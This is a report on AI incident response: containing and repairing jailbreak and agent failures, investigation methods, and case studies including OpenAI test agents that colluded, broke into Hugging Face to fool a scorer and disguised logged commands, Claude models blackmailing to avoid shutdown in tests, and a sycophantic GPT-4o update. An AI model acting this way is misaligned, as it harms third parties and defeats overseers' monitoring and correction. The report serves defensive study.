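The study assumed that a company can recognise a harmful answer after failing to catch it in time to block it. This is plausible when a slower model or a person reviews conversations later. But if the reviewer misses the attack too, the company has no example to learn from. The researchers also measured speed by the number of examples needed, and didn't report how many hours it took to adapt and release a filter.

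Even an immediate fix comes too late if one answer can cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges, or first tests a jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. In both cases, the company has time to notice the attack.

Anthropic thinks weapons development mostly fits this description, because it takes many exchanges. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic adopted rapid response for Claude Opus 4 and aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak. Until the classifiers were strengthened, it would have to rely on quicker measures.

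*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to decide how quickly a company needs to respond to a growing risk. The company first estimates how long it would take to notice and reduce the risk (one month in the example). It then estimates how much harm could occur in that time if its safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that is more than the company will accept, it has to respond faster or restrict the model. The example's imaginary company also retrains its model and classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Both times are illustrative, and a real company would need evidence from drills or past incidents that it could meet its own.

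Newer systems automate more of the response to attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for new jailbreaks and adds the attacks it missed to its store of examples. Its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that goes further and retrains a filter while the filter is in use.

### Undoing what an agent has done

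An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or operating a web browser. Blocking its next message doesn't restore a file it has deleted, so containment may have to include repairing the damage.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that handles such incidents while the agent is working. Developers write rules in ordinary language, each tied to a tool the agent uses. AIR then works in four steps:

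1. After each action, it selects the rules for the tool the agent just used.
2. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent steps to decide whether an incident described in those rules has occurred.
3. If so, the agent follows the rule's instructions for stopping and repairing the harm, then abandons its original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule, which blocks similar plans before it acts on them in future.

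In one example, a simulated household robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. The rule requires the robot to turn off the television and clean up the spill. AIR then has the robot write another rule to prevent similar accidents.

The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. These are the totals across their categories of risk:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Repeats prevented by a new rule |
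|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Operates a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The browser agent succeeded 97.7% of the time with written repair instructions and 76.6% of the time when it had to work out its own repairs.

To see whether the new rules helped beyond single tasks, Xiao and colleagues ran the same set of tasks three times. Incidents with the coding agent fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 with only nine new rules, so each rule must have covered several tasks. However, the second and third rounds repeated tasks the agent had already seen, so new tasks would have been a stronger test. Counting the harmless plans that the new rules blocked would also have made the test stronger, but the researchers don't report that number.

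AIR also had an advantage because the researchers wrote its rules from the test sets' own descriptions of each danger. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the coding agent fell to 84.6%. Some of those rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. But the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for unrelated reasons, so there were few successful browser tasks AIR could have interrupted. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

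A more basic weakness is that the agent judges its own actions. If an attacker's instructions have taken control of it, it may decide that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person. A separate model could judge the actions instead, but it would need access to the agent's environment.

Many incidents can't be repaired. The researchers treated repair as impossible in 18 of the coding agent's 25 incident categories, including posting sensitive files online. Those 18 categories accounted for 445 of the agent's 567 incidents, and in those cases AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

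In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have a complete record of the previous state, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even then, an undo can do damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept later edits to other paragraphs and left overlapping edits unresolved instead of overwriting them.

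Developers have to prepare a way to undo an agent's action before the agent takes it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the contents and a script for restoring them. A script can't take back an email or a payment, so the system delays these until every agent ahead in the queue has finalized its work.

Resetting the agent to an earlier point can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that a reset agent may repeat a payment request in slightly different words, so the payment can go through as a new one. The remedy is to keep a separate record of actions that can't be undone and have the agent reuse the recorded result instead of acting again. Only 27 of the 435 works describe any way to roll an agent back.

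## Investigating what went wrong

Containment gives a company time to find the cause of a failure. An investigation usually has five steps, and the first should happen before containment if possible, because a rollback or a new system prompt replaces the system that produced the harmful answer:

1. Staff save everything the system read, wrote and recorded during the incident.
2. They build a timeline that starts well before the first sign of trouble.
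3. They replay the incident to see whether the failure happens again, and how often.
4. They list possible causes, and the records that would support or rule out each one.
5. They change one thing at a time and replay the incident after each change.

### Saving the evidence

Investigators need the exact prompt, including the system prompt and anything else the model read besides the user's words. They also need the settings that control randomness, every tool call with its result, and each classifier's score and threshold. They should record the model version too, because a product name doesn't identify which version was running. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

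These records can show what a model did, but not why the company failed to prevent it. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need organisational records, such as those showing what changed after launch, who approved the changes, and how staff were supposed to report problems. Keeping user data raises privacy concerns, which a company can reduce by saving only the exchanges related to the incident and limiting who can open them.

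The timeline lists the first failures and what changed shortly before them, such as a new model, an edited prompt or an adjusted threshold. A change made an hour before the first failure is an obvious candidate for the cause, but investigators still have to test it, because attackers may have just discovered a weakness that had been there for months.

### Why one replay is not enough

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance that n replays all miss it is:

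(1 − p)^n

A failure that occurs 2% of the time has a 98% chance of not appearing in one replay and a 67% chance of not appearing in any of 20. It takes 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The rule of three approximates this number as 3 divided by the failure rate, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 replays.

The same arithmetic applies when engineers test a suspected cause. Suppose they delete a line from the system prompt, replay the incident 20 times and see no failure. They had a 67% chance of that result even if the line didn't contribute to the failure. With 149 replays, the chance falls to about 5%. But if they test ten such lines with 149 replays each, there is about a 40% chance that deleting at least one of them will appear to fix the failure.

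A classifier's mistake is usually easier to reproduce, because a trained classifier gives nearly the same score each time for the same text. If the new score differs clearly from the logged one, the classifier probably received different text during the incident, or a different version was running.

Agents are the hardest to replay because one run can take days and the websites the agent used may have changed since. Engineers can feed the agent the tool results recorded in the original run instead of letting it use its tools again, which also keeps the replay from repeating the harm. However, this works only as long as the agent takes the same steps as before.

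### Testing possible causes

Suppose a failure occurs in 40 of 200 replays with everything set as it was during the incident. With the previous system prompt it occurs in 38, a difference that could easily be chance. With the previous model it occurs in 2, so the model update is the likely cause. (The numbers are invented.)

Testing one change at a time can mislead engineers when two changes cause a failure only in combination. Adding either change alone to the old system causes no failure, so both seem harmless. But the failure stops when either one is removed from the faulty system, so each seems to be the whole cause. Engineers can recognise the combination by running both kinds of test.

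Investigators also need a way to avoid settling on the first plausible cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted one from aviation, where investigators trace the causes of an accident from a pilot's error back to the airline's management. They divide the causes of AI agent incidents into three kinds and list three sets of records for testing them: activity logs, system documentation and access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Each kind of cause tends to leave traces in different records.

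| Kind of cause | Examples | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, which are the same in every conversation | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the code that connects the model to its tools | Training documents, old versions of the prompt and code, replays on the system itself |
| Contextual factors, which depend on the task | An unclear request, a tool with too much access, a web page containing malicious instructions | The user's prompt, the tools' responses, each tool's permissions and known faults |
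| Cognitive errors, which are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Misreading a request, overlooking an error message | The log of actions and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes as it works |

Several kinds of cause can contribute to one incident. If a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, the malicious page is a contextual factor and the failure to filter its text is a system factor. The agent also made a cognitive error if it mistook the page's text for the user's instructions. Distinguishing these causes is useful because different people can act on each one. The developer can improve the filtering, while a business using the agent can block the page.

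The chain of thought can reveal a cause that the actions alone would not, such as a plan to cheat on a test. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing such plans can teach it to hide them. Investigators should therefore check the chain of thought against what the agent did.

### Why the checks missed it

Investigators have to explain both what triggered a failure and why the safeguards didn't stop it. If a model gives instructions for a nerve agent because the user disguised the request, they have to find out why the classifier let the answer through. If developers fix only the model, the classifier could still let a harmful answer through when someone finds another disguise.

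A check may never have run, as when Azure's filter times out. It may have run and given the wrong verdict, which investigators can see in the saved scores. Or it may have raised an alarm that nobody acted on. Retraining the classifier won't fix that, and investigators will need the record of who received the alarm, what they knew and what they decided.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

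OpenAI traced the model's flattery to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The company called this an early assessment, and its review doesn't describe retraining the model with one change left out. The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it can't show which part of the update did. Testing each training change separately means training the model again, which takes far longer than the seconds needed to delete a line from a prompt.

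The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a number. It also planned to invite some users to try updates early and publish known limitations with each update. The change to release decisions addresses the missed warning most directly. A test for flattery would have caught the problem in this update, but nobody may have written a test for the next one.

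OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced the rollback and general plans for improvement. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the fuller review of 2 May and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made early on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

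xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. There had also been a warning. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI responded in May by promising to publish its system prompts, add checks that employees couldn't bypass, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

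Grok failed again less than two months later, posting offensive replies on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a software update brought old, discarded instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

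To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three lines (Willison, 2025): one told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The last two could lead a chatbot to answer a hateful post in kind, even though they sound harmless. xAI's statement doesn't give failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

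The reforms promised in May concerned employees' edits to the prompt, but the July instructions came back through a software update, so a check on prompt edits alone could have missed them. Monitoring should have helped in both cases, and xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. But the 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so at least three hours seem to have passed between noticing the problem and disabling the chatbot. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

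Publishing system prompts lets outsiders run their own replays. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters gave Grok the same 41 political questions under different system prompts that xAI had used over time, so they could see how new instructions shifted the answers. Such a replay recreates old behaviour only roughly if xAI has since changed the model, and it can't reveal instructions that were never in the published prompt.

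### OpenAI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not part of a deployed product. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the activity, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The case is still useful here because OpenAI and outside investigators have published a lot about how they reviewed it.

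In August, OpenAI published a technical report that identified several causes of the incident, which fit the categories that Ezell and colleagues use. Training was a system factor, because it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating on tasks. The test was a contextual factor, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and they accounted for most of the trouble. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, 93% were among these 198.

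Agents also made cognitive errors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent treated this as permission.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
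| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the board or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff saved the service's storage, rebuilt it and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
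| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own models until 20 July.

On 5 July, staff treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and closed the known route. They didn't yet understand that agents were working together, or why, so the restarted tests gave other agents the same reasons to look for a new route. The May observation might have changed that decision if it had reached the staff responsible.

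OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. Staff also might not have acted on such an alert, since they had let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

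### The pause and the new controls

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, though on 29 July it found one more copy still running. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a wider pause of some aspects of training. OpenAI said the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the company's research systems and test them against attacks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

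OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and further restricted their internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now the most severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

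These changes address the missing monitors and the warnings that led to no action. The 30-minute rule still depends on how OpenAI grades alerts, since only alerts rated severe trigger it. Drills would show whether staff will pause expensive research when the evidence is uncertain.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited the evaluation group METR to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

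OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but METR's outside review gave a different account of the agents' motive. METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of making contact. They believed that the test's automatic scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. OpenAI's shorter summary, published on the same day as METR's report, also describes the agents' mistaken belief.

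The right fix depends on this difference. Hiding the answers better would have had little effect on agents that already had them. OpenAI now plans to teach models to report an impossible task and stop, which addresses the reason the agents kept going.

METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily leave out agents that saw the message board and declined to join in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI later provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then revised its report substantially, so a single short visit would have produced a less reliable account.

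Most transcripts were missing some activity, and they gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show why a company should store an agent's logs where the agent can't write to them, and record commands independently of the agent's account.

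METR couldn't replay the incident with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was sensible containment, but it removed the best way to test explanations of the model's behaviour. A company could keep one copy in a separate, closely guarded system for investigators.

Most of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on that model. One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. METR found no sign that the model had lied about the incident, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

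The report was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where one reader objected that this method "would fail catastrophically" against a more serious threat. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the incident as a failed test of the hope that people can use AI to protect themselves from AI. METR replies that nobody could have analysed so much material in the time available without AI. Using another company's model would at least have avoided having a participant review the evidence, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to share its private transcripts with a competitor's system.

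### How independent the review was

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

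The agreed scope was a greater limitation. METR answered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, or examine how the behaviour arose in training. Readers have only OpenAI's word on those subjects. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader in at least one respect, because it doesn't limit METR to the period of the incidents.

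Companies have to run the first investigation because they can't delay containment while they arrange a contract with an outside group. They can be frank about what they find, as OpenAI was about its decision to release an update that made its model flatter users. But they choose which questions to ask and what to publish. Outsiders are most useful when they can choose which evidence to review and can examine the decisions of staff and managers.

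### What the public reports left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt. METR describes the instructions only in outline. The exact wording would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI told the agents clearly enough what was off limits. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have good reason to withhold some of this information, since details of a successful attack can help the next attacker.

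That reason doesn't apply to the most important gap, the lack of information about how people at OpenAI made their decisions. The public can read what individual agents were thinking when they joined the attack, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why the observation in May didn't reach the leaders who needed it. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

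Company reports can also miss events. TNW, a technology news site, reported that in late August two outside researchers found two months of activity on a public wiki that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents. The evidence was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen them.

Governments can demand records that companies don't volunteer. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. If OpenAI kept those documents, they may explain the decisions in May and June.

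## Making and testing a lasting fix

Once investigators know why a harmful exchange got through, the company has to decide what to repair. The emergency measure has usually stopped only one version of the attack, and it may block harmless users while it stays on. A lasting fix should stop the whole class of attack and disrupt fewer harmless users.

### Where to make the repair

A company can repair the filter, the model, the product or its own procedures. The times below are rough.

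| Repair | Time | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filter | Hours to weeks | New training examples, and a risk that the filter blocks more harmless work or forgets older attacks |
| Redesign the filter | Months | Research, a new round of attack testing, and perhaps more computing for every exchange |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Computing, and possible damage to abilities that have nothing to do with the failure |
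| Change what the product can do or who may use it | Hours to weeks | Harmless users lose a feature or have to prove who they are |
| Change the release process | Weeks | Slower launches and more staff time, with no effect on the failure that has already happened |

Adding or retraining a classifier is usually the quickest of these, and Anthropic chose it for Fable 5 in June 2026. A redesign takes longer but can remove a weakness that retraining can't, as Anthropic's exchange classifier did.

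One incident may need several repairs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the Institute's own tests, where it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problems to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Isolating the tests better would prevent accidental access to the internet, but it would not stop a model from misusing access it is supposed to have.

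### Choosing a repair from the cause

Five questions about the cause narrow the choice:

1. Did the filter run, and did someone act on its alert? If not, the company should repair the software or the procedure, because a better filter would have made no difference.
2. Would a careful person applying the written policy have blocked the exchange? If not, the policy needs rewriting first. Retraining on the old text would teach the same mistake again.
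3. Could an expert have recognised the harm from exactly what the filter read? If so, the filter needs better training. If not, it needs more information, which means a redesign.
4. Could an expert who saw the whole conversation tell a harmful user from a harmless one? If not, the company has to limit who gets access or what the product can do.
5. Did the model do something harmful that nobody had asked for? Then its training needs repair, even if a better filter would have caught the result.

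By this reasoning, the fix for substitute words such as "food flavorings" is a filter that reads the prompt and response together, and the fix for penetration testing is to give access to vetted users.

These questions can give the wrong answer when an expert could spot the harm but a small filter can't learn to. A company therefore needs to limit how many times it retrains the filter before trying something else. In each case, it should also ask why its tests before release missed the failure.

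### How Sangfor retrains its filter

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Its staff used to update the filter by hand. The security team would find a new attack, analysts would assess it, annotators would label examples and engineers would retrain the filter. They could deal with three or four new threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), an automated system that has done most of this work since April 2026.

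SESG deals with two kinds of gap in a filter. The first is a new jailbreak, which disguises a familiar harmful request, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. The second is a new harmful subject, which gets through undisguised because the filter hasn't learned to block it. For instance, a bank using the filter noticed that it was letting through requests for help with gambling.

Staff find the new jailbreaks themselves, in customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. New subjects also come to light mainly through customers, but SESG looks for them too by measuring how far each conversation is from anything in the training data:

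novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

SESG measures similarity between embeddings, which represent each text's meaning. If a conversation's ten nearest neighbours all have a similarity of 0.9, its novelty is 0.1. SESG keeps any conversation more novel than 99% of the training examples, each scored against the rest of the training data. It then groups similar conversations and alerts staff once a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. A threat that turns up only a few times won't trigger an alert, so this method suits common abuse better than rare, very dangerous requests.

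Once staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak, the models work out how it disguises requests, then disguise both harmful and harmless requests the same way. If the disguise is classical Chinese, for example, this keeps the filter from learning to block everything written in classical Chinese. For a new subject, every harmless example is close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. If the harmful requests ask for help with gambling, the harmless ones might ask how to quit, so the filter can't succeed just by recognising the subject. Another automated step checks the labels and sends faulty examples back for repair.

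### Training on the filter's own mistakes

The filter already handles some of the new examples well, so SESG has the deployed version classify each one eight times. It treats an example as hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once, or if the filter's average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps every hard example. It also adds at most half as many easy examples as hard ones for whichever class (harmful or harmless) the filter handles better, and at most a quarter as many for the other class.

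The training data includes easy examples because the filter's mistakes on a given kind of prompt tend to be mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Before retraining, Sangfor's filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but it blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Training on its mistakes alone would make it overcorrect. In the gambling round, a filter trained only on hard examples blocked 8.8% of harmless requests and had an F1 (the combined score for misses and false alarms) of 90.1. With the easy examples added, it blocked 1.5% and its F1 rose to 98.6.

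Training on all 4,000 examples gave an F1 of 97.3 for gambling and 98.5 for role-play. Training on only the selected examples gave 98.6 and 98.4, so the selection makes little difference to accuracy, but it cut the training data to 2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play. It also reduces the data used in later rounds, because SESG trains every new version from the original base model on all the examples it has kept from earlier rounds. Starting from the base model also lets staff discard a bad version without carrying its faults into the next one.

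SESG then applies a release rule:

- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no older threat has lost more than 5 points, the new version can go live.
- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG writes new examples and tries again.
- In all other cases, it adds a round of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms.

After a second failure, a person takes over.

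### What Sangfor's system achieved

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and needs about two hours of human work. Updating the filter by hand took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced, meaning that the new filter passed the company's own release rule. Attackers may still find variants of those threats that work. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handled badly.

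The researchers compared the filter with eight open guard models that received no updates, and with an earlier self-updating filter from *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives F1 scores on six of the new threats.

| New threat | Sangfor's filter before | After six rounds | Best guard without updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
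| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

This is good evidence that updating a filter works, but weaker evidence that Sangfor's filter is better designed. The threats had got past Sangfor's own filter, and SESG had since been trained on each of them, while the eight open guards had not. Some of those guards may also have no rule against, say, false claims about territory, in which case letting such claims through isn't a mistake under their own rules.

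Tests on three published attacks are more convincing. The researchers reproduced these attacks separately from Sangfor's traffic, and the filter scored between 92.4 and 97.1, although AdaptiveGuard and one of the open guards did better on one of the three.

The filter did less well on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. After six rounds its score had risen slightly to 82.7, while the best open guard scored 92.6. A filter can evidently learn to distinguish help with gambling from help with quitting and still make many mistakes on other subjects. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so attacks that are spread over several messages need a different fix.

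### Learning new threats without forgetting old ones

Training a filter to stop a new attack can make it worse at stopping older ones, because training changes weights that encode what the filter learned earlier.

Yang and colleagues developed AdaptiveGuard, a very small filter, with the toll-road operator Transurban. It flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then learns from them. They compared two ways of updating the filter on ten kinds of jailbreak. One retrained all its weights, and the other trained only a small set of added weights. With either method, the filter typically blocked every held-out example of the new attack. But on ordinary prompts, its median F1 was 80 after full retraining and 85 after the lighter updates, so the lighter method better preserved its earlier performance.

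The researchers also had one filter learn all ten attacks in turn, and it stopped 100% of each. They conclude that it could still stop the earlier attacks after learning new ones. But they tested it on each attack just after it had learned that attack, so the test can't show whether it still stopped the first attack after learning the tenth.

AdaptiveGuard can also miss misinformation, because its detector looks for prompts with an unusual form and misinformation looks like ordinary text. In Sangfor's comparison, the detector never triggered an update for either misinformation threat.

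SESG limits forgetting by retraining on all the data it has kept. Its F1 on the classical Chinese attack was 96.7 when it first learned that attack and 96.2 five rounds later. But the release rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an old threat could fall 5 points every round and still pass. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

### Why training on the failed cases may not last

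If the fault lies in the model's own behaviour, the obvious fix is to train it on the right responses to the cases it got wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this works, using fictional situations where Claude could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes done so. The researchers concluded that safety training had left a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and these situations involved using tools.

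Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented cases that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then used responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and its reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

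Another training set consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases modelled on the tests. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, and is separate from the classifier policies. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

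Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores without improving results on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. But it illustrates the danger that a repaired model will pass the test while the underlying fault remains.

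Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. For broader faults, they had more success with more varied training. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

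### Evidence for and against broader repairs

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give more reason for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on several tests at once, and the leading method also improved results on a test they had never seen. For jailbreaks, the agents worked with three ways of disguising harmful requests, and the hidden test used another. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also automates such repairs.

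According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. When the agents optimised for only one test, the repair didn't carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training produced narrow repairs.

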